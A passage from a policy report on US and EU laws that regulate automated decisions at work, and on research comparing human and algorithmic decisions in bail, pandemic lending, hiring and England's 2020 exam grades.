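The city responded with another rule, which since January 26, 2026 has required delivery apps to offer a tip at checkout, with a 10 percent option, a custom amount and the choice of no tip. In *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* (2026), the New York City Mayor's Office credits the change with more than $104 million in extra income for couriers. This problem was easier to fix than lockouts because anyone with a phone can check whether an app complies.

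### Dismissal rules in California

American states have started with rules on dismissal. California's SB 947, signed on September 30, 2026, bars an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire a worker. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must review the decision and the worker must get a notice and access to the data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored the law, says the employer also needs corroborating data.

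Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 947 to meet the objections that led Governor Newsom to veto the broader SB 7. SB 947 requires employers to give notice after they use the software, while SB 7 required notice in advance. SB 947's main provisions impose no duties on employers that use software only to schedule shifts. Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026), so there is no evidence yet on the bill's effects.

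Suppose a warehouse uses software to score its workers, and one of them scores badly. If the score is the main reason for firing her, she is entitled to a review. If the software instead cuts her from 36 hours a week to 12, at $20 an hour, her weekly pay drops from $720 to $240, and she may well quit without being fired. She could argue that the cut was discipline, but she would have to show that the score caused it, and she has a legal right to the data only if the employer accepts that it was disciplining her.

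Employers may not want to cut workers' hours instead of firing them. Uber lost little by locking drivers out because other drivers were waiting, but a warehouse that halves a trained worker's hours must find someone else for the shifts. Software errors also do the most damage when they get someone fired, so a rule that covers only dismissal could do some good even where employers cut hours instead. The word "primarily" may be a larger gap because, as with New York's hiring-tool law, whether the rule applies depends on how much weight a score carries.

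Separate California privacy regulations that take effect on January 1, 2027 cover a business's use of automated technology in significant decisions, including those on pay, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026).

### Rules on monitoring, and Connecticut's exclusions

Newsom signed AB 1883 on the same day as SB 947. AB 1883 bans employers from using AI-powered surveillance to recognize, infer or predict workers' emotional states, or to collect their neural data. A companion law, AB 1331, bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. As with the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work, a supervisor may still judge moods by eye. A harder case would be software that tracks typing speed and pauses and reports a "performance" score that falls whenever someone is upset. Regulators' and courts' reading of the law will determine whether that counts as inferring an emotional state.

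Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, welcomes the package but notes that some bills are narrow and that legislators scaled others down to get them passed. Newsom vetoed a further-reaching bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members' work.

Connecticut's SB 5, signed on May 27, 2026, covers more kinds of decision than SB 947. Epstein Becker Green reports that it regulates decisions that use a person's data and concern hiring, promotion, discipline, training or material changes in the terms of employment, including termination. It explicitly excludes work assignments, hours, scheduling and productivity monitoring. These exclusions exempt harmless software such as shift planners, but they also exempt the controls that Uber and Lyft used in 2024, when they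 complied with a pay rule by changing who could work and when.

Since October 1, 2026, SB 5 has required employers that must give notice of a mass layoff to tell the state whether AI or other technology contributed to it. Starting October 1, 2027, employers must also tell workers and applicants about automated tools. Until the end of 2027, the attorney general will give employers a chance to correct violations before taking action. Illinois has required employers since January 1, 2026 to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and firing, although the state withdrew its draft of the detailed notice rules on June 2.

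### Europe's rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers far more of what the software does, but it applies only to companies that organize paid work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. These companies must explain how the systems affect task assignments, pay and working time. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the company may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological states.

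| What the software decides or records | California SB 947 | Connecticut SB 5 | EU directive (platforms only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks a worker gets | No | No | Yes |
| Shifts and hours | No | No | Yes |
| Productivity | No | No | Yes |
| Pay | No | Only a material change | Yes |
| Discipline and dismissal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" in the table can mean that the law only requires disclosure. A Spanish or German courier who learns how the app assigns deliveries still has no guarantee of getting more of them.

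Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. There is no evidence yet on its effects, and early evidence will mostly reflect how quickly each country acted. In principle, a delivery firm could also fall outside the directive's scope by having human dispatchers assign the work and judge the couriers, without automated monitoring. Few large platforms could run that way, since they have to match thousands of orders an hour.

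The larger gap is the one Adams-Prassl pointed out between platforms and other employers, and his proposals would extend most of these protections to all workplaces. The evidence from gig work offers some support for this, because it shows how easily a company can switch from one control to another when it runs them all through the same program. It is weaker evidence about ordinary employers, such as warehouses. A warehouse has a fixed number of jobs, so a pay rise doesn't bring in many newcomers to share the work, and it usually owes its employees an hourly wage while they wait for tasks.

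## Whether the fallback is worse than the algorithm

The earlier example of an audit rule was based on the assumption that recruiters make more mistakes than the program they replace. Researchers have compared people with algorithms in courts, banks, recruitment and schools, and the differences they found vary widely.

A fallback can be worse than the algorithm because it predicts less accurately, treats groups more unequally, or gives the people it affects less chance to inspect and challenge it. It can do badly by one of these standards and well by another. The comparison also has to match how decisions are made under the law. A ban leaves a person deciding alone, but someone deciding under a duty of human review still has the program's help. Some of the best-known studies measure the program deciding alone, which is rarely an option in court.

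### Judges and risk scores

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home largely by predicting whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether a machine-learning program could predict this better than judges do.

It is hard to tell whether judges decide worse than the program because researchers can see what released defendants did but not what jailed defendants would have done. If the program would release someone whom a judge jailed, the records can't show which decision was right. Judges may notice things in the courtroom that the program's data leave out, in which case the people they jail are riskier than their files suggest.

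Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, which solves part of the problem. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit crimes, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. Researchers know how all 90 people released by the lenient judge behaved, so they can have the program choose ten of them to jail. If seven of those ten committed crimes, the program's 80 releases lead to 11 crimes, compared with 14 for the strict judge. But this comparison can't show how people whom every judge jails would have behaved if released, so researchers have to estimate that.

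In a 2018 simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the program could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. The gains covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and came with smaller racial disparities. These results strongly support Mayson's view that judges predict less accurately than algorithms, although they are simulated and assume that courts would follow the program.

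Judges often don't outperform the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so a judge isn't counted as making mistakes just for preferring to release more people.

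The judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The more and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic facts such as race, and the more accurate ones to mental health, drug use and money. The less accurate judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. These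 explanations are more tentative than the main result. That result itself relies on extrapolating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, though several ways of doing so gave similar answers.

Neither study measures what happens when a court stops giving judges scores. Even if judges do worse than an algorithm, seeing its scores might not improve their decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release people and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

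Kentucky provides a closer test because judges there received new recommendations while the predictions stayed the same. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that the recommendations alone changed the judges' bail decisions. The economist Alex Albright found that recommendations to be lenient widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others. Withdrawing those recommendations might therefore have narrowed the gap, though an algorithm deciding alone might have narrowed it further.

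Judges may also use scores mainly to justify decisions they already want to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes pretrial hearings in which judges selectively cited scores in support of punitive decisions. A defendant in such a court would lose little if the score disappeared. Public pressure does not seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct.

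### Pandemic loans to Black-owned businesses

The case for automation is clearer where the task is to process applications. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studies the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent more than $800 billion to American small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed the loans in full and set their size as a fixed share of payroll, so lenders had no reason to guess who would repay. But many banks had far more applications than their staff could handle and had to decide whom to serve first.

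Online lenders with highly automated systems made 26.5 percent of their loans to Black-owned businesses, compared with 3.3 percent at small banks and 6.2 percent at the four largest banks. These lenders may have attracted different customers, so Howell and colleagues also followed smaller banks that handed their loan processing to a software company partway through the program. The share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses rose six percentage points relative to similar banks, from a base of 4.4 percent. Some of the gain came from software making small loans cheaper to process and reaching places without branches, but the rise was still 4.3 points after adjusting for loan size and the firm's location and type.

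The most direct comparison between people and software comes from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 loan applications to banks and online lenders almost at random. Black-owned businesses were 12.3 percent less likely than similar firms to get a loan when Lendio sent their application to a conventional lender, but just as likely when it went to an online lender. They were more likely to end up without any loan if Lendio sent them to a conventional lender first. The gap between lenders was larger in places with more racial hostility, which Howell and colleagues measured partly by racist Google searches.

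Bank staff were therefore a worse fallback than software by the standard of equal treatment. But the software checked payrolls and incomes without predicting who would default, which ordinary lenders also need to do. The simulations on lending data showed that removing gender or ethnicity from a predictive model can leave a bias in place or create a new one. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which analyzes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

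### Job interviews

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters then decided whether to make each applicant an offer, based on the interview and a standardized test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the main comparison covers the 53,660 people assigned to a human or an AI interviewer without a choice.

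For every 1,000 applicants, recruiters made about 97 offers after AI interviews and 87 after human ones. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17 percent more likely to start the job and still have it a month later. The firm's recruiters had predicted the opposite. Recruiters made offers to everyone they judged good enough, so the extra offers did not obviously come at other applicants' expense.

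Women and men in the AI group also reported less gender discrimination (3.3 percent of survey respondents, compared with 6.0 percent after human interviews). Applicants found the AI conversations less natural, but 78 percent of those given a choice picked the AI. About 5 percent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and 7 percent had technical problems.

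Job offers are weak evidence of quality, because recruiters scored interviews they had conducted themselves in one group and interviews the AI had conducted in the other. Retention is better evidence, and Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a later version that the people hired through AI interviews were no less productive. After the experiment, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm and a five-year research partnership with it. The setting was also well suited to AI interviews, since they followed a fixed guide and thousands of people applied for similar work. A manager hiring one senior engineer would benefit less from consistent interviews.

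A firm with tens of thousands of applicants that gave up AI interviews might reject most of them based on their résumés rather than return to human interviews. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with 36,862 applicants, found that candidates selected through an AI-assisted interview passed the final round at a rate an estimated 20 percentage points higher than those selected through résumé screening. The loss from dropping the AI could then be larger than Jabarian and Henkel's comparison with human interviews suggests.

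Other kinds of automated interview drive applicants away. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Around 85 percent of those with no interview continued their application, compared with 68 percent of those assigned a live online interview and only about 40 percent of those who had to record answers for someone to assess later. Many of the best-qualified people dropped out, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. Applicants seem to have thought that recorded interviews were less fair and meant more competition.

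Avery and colleagues then had professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score the same recordings. The tool gave women and underrepresented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and a shortlist based on its scores included over ten percentage points more women. Its scores also predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a recruiter who liked an applicant's first answer tended to rate all the later ones highly too.

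The career measure records whether applicants had found work and how senior it was, so it depends on other employers' choices. Most of the largest American companies use the tool, and some of those employers may have chosen people partly by its scores, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is. Even so, an employer that went back to live interviews with human scoring would probably lose fewer applicants but judge them less well. A law could discourage recorded interviews without discouraging the software that scores them.

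### Language models that rate applicants

Recruiters can increasingly ask a general language model to read and rate an application. Researchers can audit these models much as Agan and Starr tested employers. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, with names and pronouns suggesting a man or woman of one of four races. They gave the versions to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

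The models rated women moderately higher than men, and most also rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. This is still discrimination, although most critics of hiring software expect the reverse pattern. Gaebler and colleagues cite other audits that found gaps in the opposite direction from theirs, and they warn that results may change with the job and the applicants. Removing names and pronouns barely changed the selection gaps in their data, perhaps because the remaining text still contained clues to who the applicant was.

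Later work has not settled the direction of any bias. Avery and colleagues describe the results of résumé-screening software audits published up to 2025 as mixed, with the software reproducing or amplifying human prejudice in some of them. Developers have also replaced all the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested, and an employer can't infer from a study of an old model whether its replacement favors women or men.

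These audits measure whether a tool discriminates, but a legislator worried about displacement also needs to know whether it discriminates more than a recruiter would. Agan and Starr measured employers' bias in callbacks, and a difference in a model's average rating can't be compared with that without choosing a cutoff for rejection. A fairer test would send the same applications to the model and to recruiters and compare their shortlists, as Avery and colleagues did for interviews.

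A model is easier to test than a recruiter, as Kleinberg and his co-authors argued in principle, but this helps rejected applicants only if someone with access to the model tests it.

### What college advisers knew

People can improve on an algorithm when they learn things its data don't contain. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined an advising program at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of falling behind and specially trained advisers decided what to do. Over four years, five advisers held 5,269 meetings with 520 students and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counseling.

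Schechtman and colleagues looked for signs that advisers had used information outside students' records to choose which help to give. For example, an adviser might send one student to career counseling but not another with the same grades, test scores and family finances. If, across many such pairs, the counseled students' later grades differ systematically from their partners', the adviser may have known something the records left out. The counseling itself could also have changed their grades, so the test can't prove expertise. Five kinds of help showed such a difference, and they made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did.

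The advisers' notes suggest that they had information the software lacked, because the notes mention money trouble, personal circumstances and career plans that were not in any administrative database. The most accurate bail judges considered similar facts, but advisers can learn them over repeated conversations.

In the randomized trial, students in the program had a six-year graduation rate 7 percent higher than students with ordinary advisers, and they had earned more credits after four years. The trial tested the software, the training and the extra meetings together, so it can't separate their effects. Of the eleven institutions that ran the program, only Georgia State had significant gains, which suggests that good results depend on the advisers and the institution as well as the software. Losing the alerts would probably hurt a college's results less than cutting its advisers, as long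 as it kept frequent meetings.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England replaced a formula with human judgment within days of using it, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated the results of both. The government had canceled exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The best-known part of the episode concerns A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use for admission. *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020), written for Ofqual, describes the method.

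Schools gave each student a predicted grade and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual expected the predictions to be generous, so it started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams. It then awarded the resulting set of grades in order of the teachers' ranking. If a tenth of a school's history students had usually got an A and this year's 20 were similar, the top two got As and the third got a B at best, however good the teachers thought her work was.

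Critics objected that this held back strong students at schools with weak records. Very small classes, which were disproportionately in private schools, kept their teachers' grades. On August 17, four days after the results came out, Ofqual announced that every student would get the higher of the two grades. Scotland had already reversed its own adjustments, which had lowered 124,564 results by one grade.

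The table shows the share of A-level entries that reached each grade in the 30 subjects that Lee and colleagues compared.

| Group and grade | 2019 exams | 2020 formula | 2020 teachers | 2020 final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, A or above | 25.5% | 26.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% |
| Boys, A or above | 23.4% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| White students, A or above | 24.7% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Black students, A or above | 16.4% | 17.7% | 27.1% | 27.8% |
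| White students, C or above | 77.8% | 79.1% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Black students, C or above | 70.2% | 71.3% | 83.2% | 84.2% |

Nobody sat the exams that summer, so nobody knows which grades were right. But the share of As rose by about half in a year when schools had closed in March, and students can't have improved that much. If the aim was to predict exam results, teachers were far too generous on average. The formula matched earlier years on average because Ofqual designed it to, so that match doesn't show how many students it graded wrongly.

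Whether the gap between Black and white students grew depends on the measure. At grade A it widened from 8.3 percentage points in 2019 to 9.6 in the final grades, after narrowing slightly under the formula. At grade C it shrank from 7.6 points to under five, in part because nearly nine in ten students reached that grade, which leaves little room for a gap. The impact ratio from New York's hiring law improved even at grade A, where the rate for Black students rose from 66 percent of the white rate in 2019 to 74 percent.

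Girls' lead over boys at grade A grew from 2.1 points to 5.0, and most of that change came from the teachers' grades. Family background mattered less than the public argument suggested. According to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the formula had lowered teachers' grades more for better-off students at the top grades and more for poorer students at the lower grades. Switching to the final grades narrowed the gap between rich and poor at grade C, but the overall pattern of differences was similar to earlier years. Lee and colleagues concluded that neither set of grades systematically disadvantaged any group, though they were assessing their own organization's work.

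The formula was easier to inspect than the teachers' predictions. Critics could point to the exact rule that hurt good students at weak schools, whereas nobody outside a school could see why its teachers had predicted a B. Ofqual had told schools not to discuss the predictions with students before results day, to protect teachers from pressure. But the formula was harder to contest, because evidence about a student's own work would not have raised the number of As her school received. Two days before results day, the government offered appeals based on mock exams, which was too late to win people over. The teachers' predictions that replaced the formula were less accurate on average and less open, but students accepted them, no doubt partly because almost nobody's grade went down.

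### Requiring a person to review the decision

Many laws try to keep the algorithm and add a person who can correct it. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict only "solely" automated decisions. Others require staff to keep their discretion or to provide "meaningful" oversight, which requires that they understand the algorithm, can override it and consider other information.

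Green argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. They tend to defer to automated advice, even after being trained to check it. London police officers judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more when it is wrong. When people do override algorithms, they often do so in the wrong cases, as most of the bail judges did.

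Correcting a fairly good program is hard. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 150 wrong. A reviewer who reverses 100 of them at random will fix about 15 mistakes and create about 85, raising the total to about 220. Reversals reduce the total only if more than half of them correct a mistake. The reviewer therefore needs to be good at spotting the program's errors, which gets harder as the program makes fewer of them.

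Human review looks better if it can overturn only the kind of decision that does more harm when wrong. Suppose a reviewer can cancel dismissals but not order them, roughly as under California's SB 947, which requires a person to review some automated dismissals. If wrongly firing a worker does four times as much harm as wrongly keeping one, the review does more good than harm when more than one in five cancellations is right. A reviewer could easily beat that rate after learning, for example, that a worker's scanner was broken all week, but a reviewer who sees only the algorithm's score has no new information to judge by.

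Green's other objection is that a review rule makes a bad tool look safe. Politicians approve an algorithm they don't trust because a person will supervise it, and then the agency blames that person, often a junior employee, when it causes harm. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about it. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score that changes nothing has no purpose, and one that changes sentences needs stronger safeguards than a warning.

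Green himself cites an exception, a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Research from 2025 and 2026 helps explain when people can do this. In the AI interview experiment, recruiters judged the conversation themselves instead of being given a verdict to approve. When the AI had asked the questions, they gave the interview less weight and the language test more, and their decisions led to more hires who stayed. The college advisers also gathered their own information before acting. By contrast, the recruiters who scored recorded interviews had the same material as the AI and judged it less well, so letting them overrule its scores would probably have made the shortlist worse.

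None of these studies tests the usual legal requirement that an employee check a finished automated decision before it takes effect. Green would require an agency to test this oversight itself before adopting an algorithm for an important decision. The agency would have to publish evidence that the tool improves its staff's decisions and that the proposed oversight works, and then win public approval. Few private employers would agree to seek public approval for their software, but they could record each recommendation, each reversal and the outcome. Angelova and colleagues used records like these to find the one in ten judges whose overrides helped.

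### The answer for each type of decision

Most people working alone are probably less accurate than a good algorithm at predictions that officials make thousands of times and can check later, such as whether a defendant will return to court. A rule that removes the score could still leave defendants no worse off where judges were using it selectively, as some evidence from bail courts suggests. The effect on racial gaps depends on how local judges had been responding to the score.

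Staff are probably worse than algorithms at clerical work such as checking payrolls, especially when a backlog forces someone to decide whose application comes first. Restrictions that push lenders back to manual processing pose a real risk to minority-owned firms. In hiring for standardized entry-level jobs, AI interviews seem at least as good as human ones. The evidence on language models that rate written applications is too mixed and too dated to show whether switching to human reviewers would make decisions better or worse.

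When the decision is what help to give, as in college advising, the adviser's own knowledge is valuable, and losing the software may not hurt much if the adviser still has time to meet students. Grading is different because students care about recognition for their own work as well as accuracy. Teachers' judgments predicted exam results poorly in 2020, but the grading formula was a bad way to recognize merit because it gave strong students at weak schools no way to prove themselves.

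## How wide rules have fared

A wider rule is the natural remedy if recruiters judge applicants worse than the software they replace, or if employers can avoid a law by how they describe their hiring. Colorado passed the broadest American law of this kind in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Discrimination law already covers decisions by both people and software, but the federal government stopped enforcing part of it in 2025.

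### What a wider rule covers

A rule can be wide in the decision stages, technologies, or people and places it covers. Each kind of width blocks a different way of avoiding the rule. Critics who call a law "broad" often also mean that its duties are heavy.

| What the drafter widens | Exit it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of the decision | Making the choice earlier or later | Duties on harmless steps, such as booking interviews |
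| Technologies | Going back to a person or a checklist | Duties on judgments that leave no record |
| Actors and places | Passing the step to a vendor, contractor or neighboring agency | Duties on firms that can't see how others use their product |
| Strength of the duty | Switching to another signal, but only if the duty concerns results | Money, and more reason to use any exit still open |

Technology-neutral rules cover the widest range of technologies, because they apply whether a person, a checklist or an AI system makes the decision. Few rules are wide in every respect. The EU's Platform Work Directive, for example, covers most of what an app controls, but only at companies that run platforms.

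Strength works differently from the other three. Suppose hiring software saves a firm $8,000 a year compared with using recruiters. If a law requires a $12,000 audit of the software, the firm saves money by dropping it. If the law requires only a notice that costs $1,000, the firm keeps it. If the law requires the same audit however the firm chooses people, dropping the software no longer avoids the cost. A strong duty therefore has to cover a wide range of technologies to work, but a light one doesn't.

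### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered decisions on education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. It applied to any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in such a decision, meaning that its output assisted the decision and could change it. A bank can avoid New York's rule by adjusting its hiring formula, but it could not have avoided Colorado's that way, because a score worth 30 percent of the total can still change who gets the job.

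Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The definition included disparate impact, which occurs when a practice neutral on its face selects one protected group at a markedly lower rate. An employer would have had to run a risk-management program, assess each system at least once a year, and tell applicants about the system before using it. Rejected applicants could have learned the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed.

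Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a court would have presumed that companies that met these duties had taken reasonable care. Insurers, and banks whose regulators had issued suitable rules, would have counted as already compliant.

The act was wide in almost everything except technology. Its new duties were strong, but an employer could have avoided all of them by having recruiters screen résumés again. Nobody knows how many employers would have done so.

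Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations. In his signing statement, quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024), he objected that it departed from most discrimination law by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". Four weeks later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in an open letter (State of Colorado, 2024) to revise it. They reported businesses' fear that a very broad definition of AI and duties to disclose in advance would cost too much. They proposed to limit the act to the riskiest systems, focus on developers, and have the attorney general investigate after the fact.

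Businesses and consumer advocates took two more years to agree. They failed to reach a deal in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. Polis then set up a working group, which released a proposal in mid-March 2026. The legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

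Pressure also came from a lawsuit in the last weeks, when Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued on April 9. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) describes the company's claim that the act would force the state's own views into AI systems. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

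No judge ruled on either argument. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, xAI and Colorado's attorney general agreed to a court order on April 27. xAI would hold its main motion until the state adopted final rules under the 2024 act or any law that replaced it, and the attorney general would not enforce the 2024 act until after a ruling on that motion.

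### The replacement

The new bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1 in May 2026, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The newspaper quotes Rodriguez as saying that "everybody lost and everybody won". The bill applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that uses computation on personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. To be covered, the technology must "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company that uses it must post a notice saying so. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

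The new act drops the 2024 act's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programs and annual assessments. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the Miami Herald that the change puts more of the burden on individuals. Companies no longer have to look for bias before using a system. Instead, a rejected applicant learns that a system played a part and has to work out whether something went wrong.

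The new law is wider than the 2024 act in one respect. The 2024 act covered systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, which probably left out a formula with hand-set weights. The new law's phrase "uses computation" appears to include such a formula. An employer that replaces the learned model in its hiring software with a points formula would therefore still owe the notice, although New York's audit rule would not cover it. But the new law excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, so an employer might avoid the notice by putting the same formula in a spreadsheet and having a recruiter look over the totals.

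The legislature also excluded advertising and marketing, so an employer can still choose whom to reach before anyone applies. It excluded tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reader, so the program that condenses each résumé to four sentences would probably be exempt as long as it gave no score or recommendation. Routine scheduling is exempt only if it doesn't materially influence pay or access to a job, so a warehouse worker whose hours software cut from 36 to 12 would have a better argument in Colorado than under California's dismissal law, SB 947.

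The effect of a wide rule depends heavily on how the state proves that a score influenced a decision. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 would presume influence whenever the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. Suppose a recruiter reads each score only after deciding on the applicant. She rejects 60 of 100 applicants, and the program had recommended rejecting 50 of those 60. The draft would presume that the program influenced 50 rejections, although it changed none of them.

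The Chamber is right that agreement proves little, but the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time that the recruiter reviewed the applications independently. Only the employer can have that evidence. A Colorado employer would need records to support a decision that its software doesn't count, whereas a New York employer makes that decision privately. The Chamber would drop the test of consistency with the outcome and ask instead whether the reviewer understood the subject, reviewed the relevant information independently and had the authority to reject the result. An employer could show authority with a job description, so the strength of that standard would depend mostly on how strictly the state made employers prove independent review.

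Enforcement will be limited. The law gives the state's legal department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that it needs two-fifths of one full-time employee. Only the attorney general may enforce the new duties, and the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. According to the Chamber, the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

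California chose the opposite combination to Colorado's in its privacy regulations, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's regulations cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. They also apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, while Colorado's law covers organizations of any size, including nonprofits. But the businesses California's regulations cover generally have to offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human.

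An employer can thus avoid California's rules cheaply by assigning a trained reviewer. This could be harmless or even good for applicants if the reviewer actually does the review, but the evidence on human oversight gives little reason to expect that.

### What sank the 2024 act

Colorado's retreat is more likely to mean that strict AI laws can't survive than that broad ones can't. The replacement law "retains broad applicability", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), but drops the heavier duties. It passed in under two weeks with little opposition. Both the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch and the Colorado Technology Association testified in favor at the committee hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). If breadth had been the main complaint, a law covering anything that helps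 to "guide or assist" a decision should have met the same resistance.

The most prominent objections were also about how much the law required, rather than how many uses it covered. Polis and the Justice Department both attacked its duty to prevent unequal results, and a narrower law with that duty would have faced the same objection.

Breadth still mattered, because a law's total cost is roughly the cost of compliance per system multiplied by the number of systems covered. If an annual assessment costs $20,000, a firm with two covered systems pays $40,000 a year and a firm with 20 pays $400,000. Businesses complained in 2024 about the combination of the two. Legislators could have made the act affordable by covering fewer systems or by reducing the duties for each one, and they mostly reduced the duties.

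The lopsided votes are weaker evidence than they look. By May 2026, legislators were choosing between the new bill and an act that its sponsor had promised to revise and the attorney general had agreed not to enforce. Several supporters of strong rules, including a communications workers' union and Consumer Reports, asked for amendments at the hearing. Because the legislature removed the duty on results and the paperwork together, nobody can tell which was the greater obstacle.

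The new law should cause little displacement, since few employers will give up useful software to avoid posting a notice. But it may not improve many decisions, because employers have to explain their software but don't have to check it.

### Adding AI to civil rights law

Other states have added AI provisions to discrimination laws that already cover human decisions. An employer there who drops the software escapes the AI provisions but not the ban on discrimination.

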